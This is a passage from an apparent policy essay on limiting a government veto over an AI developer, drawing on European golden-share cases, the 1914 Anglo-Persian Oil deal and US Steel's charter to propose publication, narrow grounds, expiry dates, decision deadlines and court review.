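It was enough for the court that the permission requirement might discourage investors, even without evidence that Portugal had turned any away. This is close to Friedrich's rule applied as law. This approach lets judges examine how a veto is designed without proving how many plans it has stopped.

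US Steel's charter looks more like the Portuguese system, because the company needs the government's consent before it acts. The Belgian minister had to object in time, whereas the American government can block a listed decision by not agreeing to it.

### Rules that would limit a veto over an AI developer

The most useful rule would require the government to publish each use of the veto. The government should also disclose approvals, requests that the company withdrew, and approaches that officials made before the company asked for anything, because refusals alone would leave out most of what matters. The charter could say that only a signed written refusal counts as a veto. Officials could still phone a company, but the company would know that it could ignore the call without breaking any rule.

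Some details would have to stay secret for a while. If the president blocked a release because the model could help someone design a biological weapon, publishing the test results might increase the danger. The government could announce the refusal at once, give the full reasons to a congressional committee, and publish them later. A blanket exception for national security would be too broad, since officials would probably say that almost every decision about an advanced model involves national security.

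Written reasons would help only if the charter limited which reasons count. A charter that allowed a veto whenever "the national interest" required it would rule out almost nothing. Vetoes would be easier to check if the charter allowed the government to block a release only when tests showed that the model gave serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This limit would also reduce unnecessary caution, because managers wouldn't have to guess whether the White House might object to a harmless product.

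An early British veto had some of these limits. In 1914 the government bought control of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later BP, and the directors it appointed received a veto. The government said it would use the veto only on general policy, such as the company's effect on foreign and military affairs. The other directors could also appeal to two government departments before a veto took effect. The appeal gave the company more protection than a bare veto would have, although the departments hearing it belonged to the government that held the veto.

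An expiry date works if the veto's holder can't renew it alone. Most of Britain's temporary golden shares had ended by 1998, while many of the surviving ones had no time limit. US national emergencies have had a one-year limit since the 1970s, but presidents keep extending them. A veto over an AI developer could end after three years unless Congress or the other shareholders voted to renew it. Congress could also use the renewal vote to update which decisions the veto covers, since a lot can change in AI in three years.

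For court review to be useful, the government would need a deadline for its decision. If it could hold a release for two months while it decided, the developer might lose its customers to a rival before a judge heard the case. Under a rule like Belgium's, the developer could proceed if the government hadn't objected within, say, 21 days. That may be too short to test a very capable model, but the developer could give officials access before the period began.

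Who holds the veto and who can challenge it also matter. Because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover the president, his personal veto over US Steel may be harder to challenge than one held by a department. If a department held the veto, the government might still argue that it was acting as a shareholder and not as a regulator. Congress could settle that by passing a law that lets courts review each refusal. It could also let shareholders sue, because a developer that depends on the government for export licences and contracts may prefer not to.
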